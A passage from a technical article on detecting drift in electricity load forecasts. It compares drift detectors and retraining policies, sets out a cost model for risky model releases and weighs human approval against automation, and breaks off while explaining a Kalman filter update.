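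Seasonal changes in forecast error can also set off alarms. Kazmi and Tao applied a standard statistical test to the load errors and found that their distribution changed over time in nine of the 16 countries. They mention larger errors at peak hours as a common cause. ISO New England sets a looser target of 2.6% in summer, which would be 260 MW in the invented region. The same error set off the CUSUM on day six, so a model that exactly met this target would set off an alarm in the first week of June unless engineers had set a separate reference error for summer.

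Wind and solar errors also grow with the number of plants. Across the 16 countries, the median wind error nearly doubled between 2017 and 2021, and the median solar error grew more than fivefold. Kazmi and Tao attribute the rise in wind errors primarily to new capacity. For each extra 1,000 MW of wind output, the error rose by roughly 100 MW. A CUSUM with a reference error in megawatts would raise alarms year after year even if the forecasting model had not become worse. Dividing the errors by installed capacity largely prevents these false alarms, although grid operators still have to cover the larger error in megawatts.

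Bad data can also look like drift. The German load forecasts have a mean absolute error of 2,436 MW and a bias of 2,082 MW, so the errors are mostly in one direction. Kazmi and Tao suspect a problem with the published data, because they think it unlikely that a grid operator would keep making such biased forecasts for years. A bias detector run on these data would raise alarms constantly.

### A threshold that moves

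A fixed threshold works for a household or region only while its electricity use stays equally regular. In *DA-LSTM*, Bayram, Aupke and colleagues (2023) propose a detector that adjusts its threshold to past variation. (LSTM, or long short-term memory, is a neural network for sequences.) At the end of each day, the detector estimates the distribution of that day's load and that of all previous days. It then calculates the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

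The software raises an alarm and updates the network if only a small share of past days had a divergence as large as today's. Bayram and colleagues tried shares of 7%, 10% and 15%. Large divergences are common in a household with irregular habits, so it takes a larger one to set off the alarm there.

The method is described as free of a preset drift threshold, which is true of the divergence, but someone still has to choose what share of days to treat as extreme. That share also sets the false alarm rate. At 7%, about 7% of new days will trigger an alarm even if nothing changes, or some 25 days a year. Because the detector uses load rather than forecast errors, a cold day can also trigger it even if the forecast was perfect.

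The test used a year of ten-minute data from each of nine Swedish households, with roughly the last two months held back to score forecasts one hour ahead. The average percentage error was 8.00% for a network that was never updated, 7.36% with the detector set to 7%, 6.04% with the detector set to 15%, and 4.39% for a network updated daily without a detector. At the 7% setting, the detector raised no alarms in three households, yet daily updates lowered the error in all three by 14% to 46%. Either the detector missed real changes, or updating helps even when nothing has changed. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, and single households are much more erratic than a region.

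### Warnings before the actuals arrive

A detector that uses forecast errors always detects drift late, because the error of a day-ahead forecast is unknown until the next day. A CUSUM then needs several more days to signal drift. The inputs are available when the forecast is made, so monitoring them could in principle give a warning in time for the next day's decisions.

NERC advises companies to warn users when inputs fall outside the range in the model's training data. The simplest check compares each input with its minimum and maximum in that data. This would flag an unprecedented cold spell while there is still time to start more plants. It would miss new combinations of familiar values, such as a 75-degree night in January, if the training data include 75-degree July afternoons and freezing January nights. Checking combinations is harder because, with many inputs, almost every day has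 some combination that the training data lack.

Distribution tests look for a broader change. A program can use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance to compare last month's temperatures with those in the training data. A detector called D3 trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and raises an alarm if the classifier succeeds. *Enhancing Forecasting Accuracy in Dynamic Environments via PELT-Driven Drift Detection* (Pawar, Hollweg and colleagues, 2025) uses PELT, an algorithm that searches for the dates that best divide a series into stretches with stable statistics. In its simplest form, PELT adds up the squared distance of each reading from the average of its stretch, plus a fixed penalty for every dividing date, and chooses the division with the lowest total. The penalty stops it from putting a dividing date between every two readings.

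Pawar and colleagues ran PELT on 26,287 hourly readings of input data from an office building in California, covering 2018 to 2020. They then retrained a neural network on only the data after the last change PELT found. Its mean absolute error was 44% lower than that of a network trained on all the data. But they ran the search once, on stored data, so the result gives little indication of how soon PELT would have raised an alarm in service. They also count seasonal changes in the building's electricity use as correct detections, though these would be false alarms for a grid forecast that already uses temperature and the calendar.

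A more basic limit of all such tests is that a detector using only inputs can find changes in P(X) but not in P(Y|X), as Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) point out in *The Window Dilemma*. Input tests would miss the new solar panels in the invented region because the temperature, hour and day of the week look exactly as before. A hot summer could also set off alarms even if the model were still accurate.

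A model's uncertainty is another possible warning sign of drift. Some models forecast a range instead of a single number, and a well-built one gives a wider range for conditions that were rare in its training data. Control-room operators can take a wide range as a sign that tomorrow is hard to forecast, but not as proof that the model is out of date, since a spring day with patchy cloud is hard for any model to forecast. After solar panels are installed, a model with the old inputs might still give a narrow range around the wrong number.

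Grid operators that run several models, as PJM and ERCOT do, can also monitor how much the models' forecasts differ. If the training data stop at 100 degrees and tomorrow's forecast is 104, a linear model that adds 100 MW per degree will predict 400 MW more load than it would at 100 degrees, while a decision tree will predict the same load as at 100. Operators can see this gap a day before they have the actual load to check the forecasts against. Similarly, STUDD, one of the detectors that Gower-Winter and colleagues list, trains a second model to imitate the first and monitors when the second fails to match it.

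Models trained on the same outdated data tend to make the same mistake. Three models trained before the solar panels were connected could agree to within 20 MW and all be about 420 MW too high. Their agreement is weak evidence that the forecast is right, and only the measured values, or news of the panels from the company that connected them, would reveal the error.

### When drift affects only some conditions

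Even error detectors can miss a change that affects a small part of the input range. Suppose new air conditioners add 150 MW to demand on days above 90 degrees, and a 90-day summer has nine such days. The average bias for the summer rises by only 15 MW, although the forecast is 150 MW too low on the days when the grid has the least spare capacity.

*An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* presents a method for detecting localized drift when actuals are expensive to obtain. The method spends part of a limited measurement budget near conditions that produced large errors in the past, and the rest on conditions that nobody has checked for a long time. It then monitors the average of the few largest errors and how much the errors vary, instead of the average of all errors. The monitor is an exponentially weighted moving average, which gives each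 new value a fixed weight and shrinks the weight of older values step by step.

A grid operator usually measures total load anyway, so the measurement budget matters less than the choice of which forecast errors to average. The operator can't choose when 95-degree days occur to test its model, but it can keep a separate record of errors on those days, carry it over from one summer to the next, and check it after each heatwave. With nine such days a summer, there will be little evidence, and an alarm may come only after bad forecasts have caused damage.

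### How detectors do on energy data

Most tests of drift detectors on energy data follow the same design. Researchers train a model on the first part of a data set, then move through the rest in time order and retrain the model whenever the detector signals drift. They compare its forecast errors with those of a model that is never retrained, and often with those of a model retrained on a fixed schedule.

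Derzsi and colleagues did this for the electricity use of a German daycare centre and the heat demand of a district heating network in Munich. For each, they trained random forests (large groups of decision trees) on one year of hourly data and forecast the next year one hour ahead.

| Method | Daycare: mean absolute error | Daycare: models used | Heating: mean absolute error | Heating: models used |
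|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.479 kW | 1 | 124 kW | 1 |
| DDM | 0.503 kW | 10 | 97 kW | 16 |
| ADWIN | 0.436 kW | 27 | 90 kW | 34 |
| Daily retraining | 0.355 kW | 365 | 72 kW | 365 |

Daily retraining performed best both times, and at the daycare centre DDM was slightly worse than not retraining the model at all. The comparison somewhat overstates ADWIN's performance, because the researchers tuned its sensitivity on the same year they used for scoring.

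The daycare centre data also allow a rare measurement of detection delay, because the date of the change is known. The centre closed on 16 March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and DDM raised its alarm three days later, on 19 March. That is quick, but few changes are as abrupt as a closure. In the heating network, ADWIN raised one alarm in early winter and a second within about a week. The model retrained after the first alarm had very little data to learn from, and Derzsi and colleagues think its errors probably caused the second.

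Their later and larger study covered 35 heating and ventilation devices in 14 German buildings, with forecasts up to 24 hours ahead. They ran 525 simulations, combining each of three model types with the drift detectors ADWIN, DDM, EDDM and KSWIN and comparing the results with models that never changed. For heat exchangers, every combination reduced the average error, by 9% to 36%. For boilers, ten of the 12 combinations increased it. For air handling units, ADWIN reduced the error by 14% to 26%, but EDDM increased it by 55% to 75%.

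Derzsi and colleagues conclude that the timing of an alarm matters more than the number of retrainings. That may be right, but each alarm in their setup also determined how much data the next model was trained on, which could be as little as 28 days. The loss of accuracy at the boilers, where the original models were already good, could come from too little training data as much as from bad timing.

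The best method varied across the earlier studies that the same group summarises. Lima and colleagues paired seven detectors with ten kinds of model. Page-Hinkley and KSWIN did best on artificial data, while EDDM, which did so badly on the air handling units, was among the best on real data from a bike-sharing scheme. Toquica and colleagues found differences of only 2% to 5% between retraining strategies for homes. For university buildings in Spain, Mariano-Hernández and colleagues found that daily retraining did best, with KSWIN close behind and fewer than half as many retrainings.

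None of these studies used a grid operator's regional forecast. A region's load is smoother than a boiler's, and its forecasters have better inputs, so the percentages probably don't carry over. The finding that no detector is best everywhere does seem to carry over, which suggests that a grid operator should test several on its own past errors. The studies also measured how good the forecasts were after retraining, not whether the alarms were correct.

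### The trouble with the standard benchmark

The best-known data set for testing drift detectors contains 45,312 half-hourly records from the electricity market in New South Wales, Australia. The task is to predict whether the price will go up or down. In *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, Žliobaitė (2013) counted more than 40 experiments that had used the data set and showed that a high score on it is little evidence that a detector works well.

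Prices in these data tend to rise for many half-hours in a row and then fall for many in a row. A rule that predicts a repeat of the last movement is right 85% of the time, compared with 51% if the movements were independent. Only two of the methods Žliobaitė tested beat this rule.

Žliobaitė then tested a detector that raises alarms at random. After each alarm, the model starts learning again from the latest data. The model ignores all inputs and predicts whichever movement has been more common since the last alarm. With no alarms, it always predicts a fall and is right 58% of the time. Its accuracy rises as alarms become more frequent, reaching 85% with one every half-hour. A detector can therefore improve the score without detecting drift, just by making the model discard old data more often.

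Researchers still use the benchmark. *AIBL* (2026) tests a new learning method on it but does not report how fast the method recovers from drift, because the data do not record when drift occurred. The creators of DDM showed several abrupt drifts on the same data in 2004, but *Sequential Regression Learning with Randomized Algorithms* (2025) finds none in the errors of its adaptive model and attributes this to the model's ability to adapt. However, the model's error rate settled at about 14.6%, almost the same as that of the rule that repeats the last movement.

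The criticism applies to load forecasting too, since load errors are also autocorrelated. A fair test would compare a detector with the same number of alarms at random times, and with a simple correction that adds part of yesterday's error to today's forecast. If the detector can't beat both, its alarms contain no useful information about drift. Testing methods are still changing, and *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) proposes another framework for evaluating detectors.

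### The window argument

Gower-Winter and colleagues argue that drift detection is ill-posed, meaning that it has no single answer. A detector compares an older window of data with a newer one, but choosing the right windows requires knowing when the change happened, which is what the detector is supposed to find out. Depending on the windows chosen, the same data may show a large change, a small one or none.

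They illustrate this with a random variable whose average rises in small steps from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. Cutting the data in the middle gives two halves whose averages differ by about 5, even though the true difference between start and end is 10. Moving the cut towards one end makes the averages represent that end better and the other end worse.

Rooftop solar in the invented region has the same problem. If it grows by 600 MW a year, net load at 1 p.m. on a sunny day falls by about 8 MW from one week to the next, too little for any detector to pick up, and by 420 MW from one April to the next. Comparing April with January mostly measures the season. Trying many split points, as ADWIN does, makes it more likely that one of them falls near an abrupt change, but it can't date growth that happens gradually.

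Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the true dates of drift, so researchers can't check a detector's alarms against them. They instead cite better predictions as evidence that the detector works. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this a fallacy because frequent retraining on recent data improves predictions whether or not the alarms are correct, as with Žliobaitė's random alarms.

They also compared detectors attached to two simple classifiers with methods that use no detector, on 11 data streams that included the electricity benchmark, insect sensors and weather records. On the electricity data, a simple classifier that was reset every 60 records was right 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.4% when it used DDM and 82.3% when it used ADWIN. When all the leading methods had to update on the same schedule, ordinary random forests retrained at regular intervals, either on recent data or on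 all data so far, came first on all 11 streams.

These results are strong evidence that the choice of model and regular retraining matter more than the detector. They are weaker evidence that detectors add nothing, because the experiment did not test the winning random forests with a detector. It also used default settings, and all 11 tasks were classification rather than forecasts of quantities such as load.

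Gower-Winter and colleagues themselves reject the conclusion that detection is pointless. They want detectors to show where and how the data have changed, not only that they have. A grid operator can reply more directly by asking a narrower question. Its engineers need to know whether day-ahead errors for summer evenings now exceed the level they assumed when they set the reserve, rather than whether P(Y|X) has changed in some absolute sense. This question has a definite answer once they have fixed the reference error, the allowance and the threshold, and their choice of windows reflects what they care about.

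Unlike a researcher with an anonymous data stream, they can also often check an alarm by looking up whether a data centre opened, a meter failed or a tariff changed in the week when the CUSUM began to climb. Gradual changes with many small causes are harder to confirm, so the window argument still largely holds for them.

The drawback of the narrower question is that an alarm means only that errors have been too large for too long. Both the three-day storm and the lasting rise to 260 MW meet that condition, so the alarm alone can't justify retraining.

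## Deciding when to retrain

When a drift detector raises an alarm, retraining is only one possible response. If a faulty meter caused the alarm, engineers should repair the meter. If a storm caused it, they should wait for the storm to pass. A new data centre probably justifies retraining, but only after it has run long enough to provide useful data.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into software that can continue, retrain, alert a person or return to the previous model. The software retrains only if a detector has raised an alarm, enough actual values have arrived, and the current model has measurably lost accuracy. If there are signs of drift but another condition fails, it alerts a person and keeps the current model. A new model must pass a trial before full release.

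They compared this procedure with six simpler policies on 13 data streams, and it sometimes did meaningfully worse, contrary to their prediction. When the penalty for retraining was small, policies that retrained often scored best, and when each retraining counted as much as one wrong prediction, dropping the trial improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams. At higher penalties, the procedure beat all three of scheduled retraining, alarm-triggered retraining and no retraining on only four streams. Even on a stream with deliberately corrupted inputs, it scored below policies that simply retrained. But the score counts every wrong prediction equally, so preventing one disastrous release improves it little, even though that is a grid operator's main reason for having a trial.

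### Retraining on a schedule

Retraining on a fixed schedule needs no drift detector and lets staff plan their checks. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026) trained new models every month on German grid data, using the latest month for validation and all earlier data for training. ERCOT retrains its models of flexible customers every day. Both intervals are guesses about how fast customers' behavior will change.

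The most direct evidence from a grid operator suggests that retraining can be infrequent. According to *Classification of load forecasting studies by forecasting problem* (2019), López and colleagues tested several retraining frequencies for hourly forecasts of Spanish demand, made for the transmission operator REE, and found no further improvement from retraining more than once a year. The result predates the recent growth in data centres and rooftop solar, and national demand tends to change more slowly than demand in a single district.

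*ML-Based Bidding Price Prediction for Pay-As-Bid Ancillary Services Markets* (Bezold, Baur and Sauer, 2025) forecasts the prices that suppliers of reserve power receive in Germany. Weekly or monthly retraining changed the calculated revenue only marginally and sometimes lowered it. Daily retraining would need about 30 times as much computing as monthly retraining.

The largest test of retraining intervals used retail sales data. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, ran ten kinds of model on 28,298 daily series from Walmart and 15,053 weekly series from online sellers. Retraining less often barely affected the accuracy of single-number forecasts, and even a year without retraining usually reduced it by less than 5%. Retraining monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by 75%.

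Two details limit what a grid operator can conclude from this result. Zanotti attributes it to sales patterns that did not drift significantly, so the test shows what happens when a model has little new to learn. Forecasts of a range of outcomes also lost more accuracy than single-number forecasts, up to 5% or 6% on the Walmart data. Grid operators set reserve by the rare large errors at the edge of that range, so a model may already be too outdated for setting reserve even if its average error still looks fine.

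When the data do change, a model without updates can become much less accurate than one that is updated. *An Efficient Model Maintenance Approach for MLOps* (2024) reports that, on electricity data from New South Wales, the mean absolute error without updates was almost three times that of a periodically updated model. On data from Zurich, it was about 36% higher. The paper also tests "informed" retraining, which depends on a measure of how similar old and new data are. At best, this matched periodic updates in New South Wales, and in Zurich its error was 3% to 24% higher, depending on the version.

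### Retraining on an alarm

The usual argument for retraining only after a detector finds a change in the data is that it avoids needless work. In *Prepared for the Unknown*, Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues (2025) tested this argument on forecasts of processor and memory use for eight servers at the bank ING. They compared detector-based retraining with ING's practice of retraining monthly.

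The detector reduced the number of retrainings by 50% to 67%. Forecasts were better for seven of the 16 series, equal for one and worse for eight, mostly by small amounts. One server with short, sudden changes had larger increases in error, of 5.7% for processor use and 19.2% for memory. After each alarm, the detector has to collect new reference data before it can raise another, and it apparently missed changes during that time. The data covered only nine months, so the detector avoided a few retrainings per series.

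*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) describes a much larger comparison, run in August 2026, with 3,933 simulated runs. Each policy could retrain the model only 5, 10 or 20 times, and each new model entered service after a delay. The data were artificial or came from network security and consumer loans. Dasari rejected a wind-farm data set because it did not allow enough independent tests. The table shows the share of correct predictions after drift began in the artificial data, for a model that stays fixed between retrainings.

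| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Alarm when errors pass a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Alarm from ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Scheduled retraining clearly performed best under abrupt and gradual drift. It did slightly worse under recurring drift, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. The error threshold used 66% to 77% of its retrainings on chance errors before any drift had occurred. ADWIN rarely detected gradual drift and left most of its retrainings unused.

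Much of this depends on the cap on retraining. A grid operator without a cap would not run out of retrainings after a few false alarms, although the number of new models its staff can check may impose a similar limit. Dasari also found that the choice of policy made no practical difference if the model learned a little from every new observation. These small updates are themselves a form of adaptation, and they raise the same questions about bad data as a full retraining.

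Retraining schedules need to account for how long retraining takes. In these simulations only one retraining could run at a time, so when each took 520 steps and the schedule called for one every 500, the software skipped every second retraining. Under the same limit, a grid operator whose training and checks take 35 days would get a new model only every other month from a monthly schedule.

### Retraining on expected benefit

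A third approach estimates what retraining would gain and compares that with its cost. CARA, the Cost-Aware Retraining Algorithm of Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, starts from the predictions that the model has to make now. For each one, *q*, the software goes through the latest *n* examples with known outcomes and calculates

staleness(*q*) = (1/*n*) × the sum of similarity(*q*, *x*) × error(*x*).

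The similarity is near 1 if the conditions in example *x* are close to those in *q*, and near 0 if they are far apart. The error is 1 if the current model got *x* wrong and 0 otherwise. The software adds up the staleness of all current predictions, then subtracts the same sum for the model's training data, so a task that was always hard doesn't count as stale.

In load forecasting, CARA would count errors on hot days heavily in July and hardly at all in January, which seems right. But it could not account for the effect of heat pumps that households installed over the summer until it had some data from cold days.

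One version of CARA retrains when staleness passes a threshold, another when total staleness since the last retraining does, and a third at a fixed interval. CARA picks the threshold or interval that would have had the lowest cost on past data. On the New South Wales price benchmark, the threshold version retrained 2.4 times on average, and ADWIN retrained 20 times. CARA's total cost was 8% above the lowest possible with hindsight, compared with 286% for ADWIN.

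On all three real data sets in the paper, ADWIN was more accurate than every version of CARA, contrary to the abstract's claim that CARA is more accurate than drift detectors. On the electricity benchmark, ADWIN's accuracy was 72% and CARA's was 68% to 70%. CARA's advantage is therefore in cost, and it depends on the cost assigned to each retraining.

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, base the decision on predicted future performance. Their method, UPF (Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster), fits a simple regression to a record of how past models scored on later data. The regression predicts a model's score from its training date, the date of use, the time between them and a summary of how the data have shifted. UPF applies it to the current model and to models that haven't been trained yet. It then estimates the total future cost of retraining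 now and of keeping the current model, takes the 95th percentile of each as a pessimistic estimate, and retrains if the estimate for retraining is lower.

UPF had the lowest total cost on six of seven data sets, all of them classification tasks. On the electricity price benchmark, when the retraining cost was set low, it retrained 2.5 times on average and reached 75% accuracy. A policy with perfect foresight would have retrained 5.6 times and reached 83%. To use UPF, a grid operator would have to keep its old models and score them on later months, and it could use backcasts to do this.

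PILOT, described in *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (Kwak, Jung and Park, 2027), comes closer to load forecasting. It trains a small neural network on the recent history of a model's errors, including their sign, average size and average square. The network predicts how much the average squared error over the next 48 hours will exceed that of the past 48. PILOT retrains the forecasting model when this prediction is unusually high, but not within 100 hours of the previous retraining.

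PILOT had the best average rank among seven retraining policies, including ADWIN, CARA and UPF, with each of three forecasting models. With one model, though, its lead over a fixed schedule was too small to be reliable. Five of the eight test data sets concern electricity, four from transformers and one with 321 series of consumption, but none is a grid operator's own forecast.

Kwak and colleagues then spaced the same number of retrainings evenly to see whether timing mattered. On four data sets, all of them electricity, this was worse than not retraining at all, and in one case the squared error rose by 23%. This may not be strong evidence against schedules, because on the same data a fixed schedule with almost the same number of retrainings had lowered the error by about 1%, and two such similar schedules should not differ so much. Each retraining used only the latest 1,000 readings, about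 six weeks of hourly data, so the outcome may have depended on which weeks those were.

PILOT also predicts a rise in error, which retraining may not fix. Errors rise before and during a heatwave even if the model is new. When Kwak and colleagues trained the network to predict the gain from retraining instead, the average results were about the same. The choice of what to predict could matter more for a region's load, where much of the error comes from the weather forecast.

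### Adding the risk of a bad release

*Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (Katz, 2026) states the basic rule, which is to retrain when the expected loss from waiting exceeds the cost of retraining. In simulations with artificial data, a policy that estimated this loss directly cost 20% less than a well-tuned calendar schedule but 16% more than a well-tuned CUSUM detector. A simpler threshold, based on how far the model in service had diverged from a continuously updated copy, cost 2.5% less than the CUSUM detector. The principle is sound, but the loss from waiting is hard to estimate.

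For a grid operator the rule needs another term, because a retrained model can do damage that has nothing to do with the cost of computing. It should retrain if

expected saving > retraining cost + chance of a bad release × damage from a bad release.

A bad release is a new model that enters service and seriously harms grid operation before anyone withdraws it. In the invented region, suppose retraining would lower the mean absolute error by 20 MW for a month of 720 hours, and each megawatt-hour of error costs $10 in fuel and balancing power. Retraining would then save 20 × 720 × $10 = $144,000. Retraining and testing cost $5,000. A bad release costs $20 million. That is roughly the harm from disconnecting 1,000 MW of customers for two hours if each megawatt-hour they lose is worth $10,000.

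If the chance of a bad release is 1%, the expected cost of retraining is $5,000 + $200,000 = $205,000, and the grid operator should keep the old model. The expected cost falls to $25,000 if the chance is 0.1%, which makes retraining clearly worthwhile.

The same figures can be used to set a retraining schedule. Suppose the extra error starts at zero after each retraining and grows steadily to 20 MW after a month (720 hours). The hourly cost of staleness then rises each hour by *r* = $200/720, or about $0.28. If *K* is the expected cost of one release, retraining every *T* hours costs an average of *K*/*T* + *rT*/2 per hour, which is lowest when *T* = √(2*K*/*r*).

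| Chance of a bad release | Expected cost of a release | $144,000 saving minus that cost | Cheapest interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5,000 | $139,000 | 8 days |
| 0.1% | $25,000 | $119,000 | 18 days |
| 0.5% | $105,000 | $39,000 | 36 days |
| 1% | $205,000 | −$61,000 | 51 days |

The decision depends on whether the chance of a bad release is above or below about 0.7%, and a single forecast's record is too short to establish which. To be 95% confident that the chance is below 0.7%, a grid operator would need about 430 releases in a row without a bad one, which would take 36 years of monthly retraining. The operator therefore has to rely on the quality of its checks and on what it knows about how releases fail.

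The saving is also uncertain. If an alarm has only a 15% chance of reflecting a lasting change, and retraining after a false alarm saves nothing, the expected saving falls to $21,600. Retraining would then cost more than it saves, even if the chance of a bad release were only 0.1%. Waiting a few more days to rule out a storm as the cause may be worth more than responding faster.

Keeping the old model can also cause a disaster. If keeping it for another month adds a 0.5% chance of the same $20 million loss, the expected saving from retraining rises from $144,000 to $244,000. Retraining is then worthwhile even with a 1% chance of a bad release. CARA, UPF and PILOT can't make this comparison because they use average errors or counts of mistakes, which one missed evening peak barely changes. Regol and colleagues mention the risk of deploying a new model but include it in a fixed retraining cost.

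### The case for automation

The cost rule applies whether or not a person approves the release. The strongest reason to release models without a person's approval is the number of models. *Local Short Term Electricity Load Forecasting* (2017) says local forecasting requires a company to train and update thousands of models at once, often every month. Oncor, a Texas network company, has more than a million distribution transformers. *Massively Digitized Power Grid* (2022) recommends a separate model for each transformer if there is enough computing power, because separate models introduce fewer errors than grouping the transformers.

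Suppose the invented region has 3,000 local models and an engineer spends 15 minutes reviewing each new version. Monthly retraining would then require 750 hours of review each time, enough work for nearly five full-time engineers. People who approve thousands of almost identical releases would probably soon stop reading them.

Review is also worth much less for a small model. If it lowers the chance of a bad release from 1% to 0.1%, it saves an expected $180,000 per release of the main regional forecast, but only $180 per release of a substation model whose failure would cost $20,000. A grid operator could reasonably release the local models automatically and still have a person approve the regional one, provided a single fault can't spoil thousands of local models at once.

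Grid operators can also use one shared model instead of thousands of separate ones. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025) describes one such model, which forecasts every node of a transmission network and is retrained every few days to weeks. A person would then have only one release to approve each time, although a bad release would affect every node.

The other main reason is the harm from stale models. In the invented region, each week that a retrained model waits for approval after the new data centres open adds two or three hours in which the forecast error exceeds the reserve. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues scheduled retraining for the end of the week partly because a data scientist has to be available to check the new model. That delay is acceptable for a bank's servers but could be harmful for a grid in a heatwave. Some companies may have no one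 to check new models, as with the model that PJM dropped, and their realistic alternative to automatic retraining would then be no retraining.

### Five premises

These are good reasons, but they show only that automation is cheaper and faster. To conclude that it also improves operation, a grid operator has to accept five further premises:

1. Recent data resemble the conditions that are coming. A model that fits a mild spring well may still be wrong in the first heatwave.
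2. The records are correct. Otherwise the new model learns the fault in the meter.
3. The forecast did not alter the records. If a high forecast leads large customers to cut their use, the measured load is lower than it would otherwise have been, and the next model learns from the lower figure.
4. The acceptance score reflects operational harm. A candidate can have a lower average error than the incumbent and a larger one at the evening peak.
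5. Users can cope with an unannounced change. A control-room operator who has learned to add 100 MW to the forecast on hot days will add too much once a new model has removed that bias.

The case for automation only requires each premise to hold often enough, so a single exception does not refute it. With the figures above, the total chance of a bad release has to stay below 0.7% per retraining. If the five premises fail separately and equally often, each can cause a bad release no more than about once in 700 retrainings. But they may fail together. For example, a storm can damage meters, cause unusual demand and lead the grid operator to curtail customers, all in the week that the next model is trained on.

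Most of the assumptions matter just as much when a person approves the release. An engineer who looks only at the average error will accept the same bad model as the software. Human approval makes retraining safer only if the engineer knows about something missing from the software's data, such as a meter failure, and has the time and authority to stop the release.

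## Methods of adapting a forecasting model

Methods of adapting a forecasting model range from adding a correction to the finished forecast to refitting every parameter. Smaller changes need only a few days of data but can fix only simple errors. Larger changes can fix almost any error, but they need more data and risk losing more of what the old model learned.

### Correcting the finished forecast

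Bias correction leaves the model unchanged and adds its average recent error to each new forecast. In the invented region, the new data centres make forecasts 100 MW too low on average. If engineers average each hour's errors over the past 30 days, the correction reaches 50 MW after 15 days and 100 MW after 30. A seven-day average reaches 100 MW in a week, but even if daily errors are independent, its standard error is 94 MW, almost as large as the bias.

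A more refined version uses patterns in the errors. In *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*, De Vilmarest and Goude (2021) fitted a regression that predicts the next errors from those of the last 24 available hours. Their data came from an undisclosed place with an average load of 1,100 MW. In early 2020, before the pandemic, the correction lowered one model's mean absolute error from 20.7 to 19.3 MW, but raised that of another model that already included its own correction from 23.0 to 23.7 MW.

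Bias correction can't fix an error that depends on the temperature, and it keeps adjusting for a temporary disturbance after the disturbance ends. If a storm makes forecasts 300 MW too low for three days, a correction based on the average error over seven days adds 129 MW to the forecast for the first normal day.

### Reweighting a blend of models

A grid operator that combines its models in a weighted average, as PJM does, can adapt by changing the weights. Software raises the weight of a model if giving it more weight would have reduced the combined forecast's recent errors. If one model is 300 MW too high and another is 200 MW too low, weights of 40% and 60% cancel the error. The weights can change within days because there are so few of them.

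If the weights are positive and add up to one, the blended forecast always stays within the range of its members' forecasts. When every model forecasts too high, no such weights can correct this, and engineers have to add one that forecasts too low. But adding more models doesn't always help. When De Vilmarest and Goude added 72 candidates to the blend one at a time, the error in a trial month fell sharply at first, then slowly rose.

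### Updating only the load profile

*Adaptively coping with concept drifts in energy time series forecasting using profiles* (Heidrich, Ludwig and colleagues, 2022) presents a method from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The method splits the forecast into a load profile and a remainder, and updates only the profile after training. The profile is the typical load at each hour, with one version for working days and another for weekends and holidays. A linear regression forecasts the remainder from the calendar, the weather and recent remainders.

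In the fastest version, software updates each hour of the profile after every day of the same type:

new profile = 0.7 × old profile + 0.3 × latest load.

If load rises by 100 MW, the working-day profile rises by 30 MW after one working day, 51 MW after two and 83 MW after five. The weekend profile usually gets only two updates a week, so it rises by 51 MW after the first weekend. A slower version gives equal weight to each of the past 28 days and takes 28 days to adapt fully.

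The fast profile is also more sensitive to bad data. If a faulty meter fails to record 50 MW of load for one working day, the fast profile falls by 15 MW. The 28-day profile, which averages about 20 working days, falls by only 2.5 MW, though the error stays in the average for four weeks.

Heidrich and colleagues tested the method by adding artificial changes to the load of three consumers on a university campus. They divided each model's mean absolute error by that of a rule that repeats the previous week's load. For one consumer with a sudden, permanent change, the model with a fixed profile had a ratio of 2.09 without retraining and 0.70 with retraining every 30 days. The model with the fast profile had a ratio of 0.63 without retraining and a slightly worse 0.65 with it. Fitting the model took less than a second, compared with 105 and 517 seconds for two neural networks.

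These artificial changes shifted load by the same amount at every hour of the day, which suits the method because it assumes that drift affects only the level of load. The method also did well on three Portuguese consumers with real changes. But the heat pumps in the earlier example violate the assumption, because they add 100 MW more on a 15-degree day than on a 45-degree day. A profile that has adapted to the milder days would still be about 100 MW too low on the first very cold day.

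### The Kalman filter

An additive model forecasts load as a sum of curves, each for an input such as temperature or time of year. EDF, the main French electricity supplier, uses such models as its lead forecasting tool. When customers' response to an input changes, engineers can keep the shape of that input's curve and multiply it by a new coefficient. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) does this with a Kalman filter, which revises its estimates after each new measurement. The filter updates ten coefficients, far fewer than the full model contains.

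With a single coefficient, the filter is short enough to write out. Suppose that afternoon demand in the invented region is 10,000 MW at 75 degrees and rises by *θ* megawatts for each degree above that. Write *x* for the number of degrees above 75 and *y* for the demand above 10,000 MW. The filter rests on two assumptions:

- *y* = *θx* + noise with variance *σ*², so one day's demand is an imperfect measure of *θ*.
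- *θ* changes from one day to the next by a random amount with variance *q*.

The software stores an estimate *θ̂* and the variance *P* of that estimate's error. Each day it calculates

1. the forecast error, *e* = *y* − *θ̂x*
2. the gain, *K* = *Px*/(*x*²*P* + *σ*²)
3. the new estimate, *θ̂* + *Ke*
4. the new variance, *P* − *KxP* + *q*.

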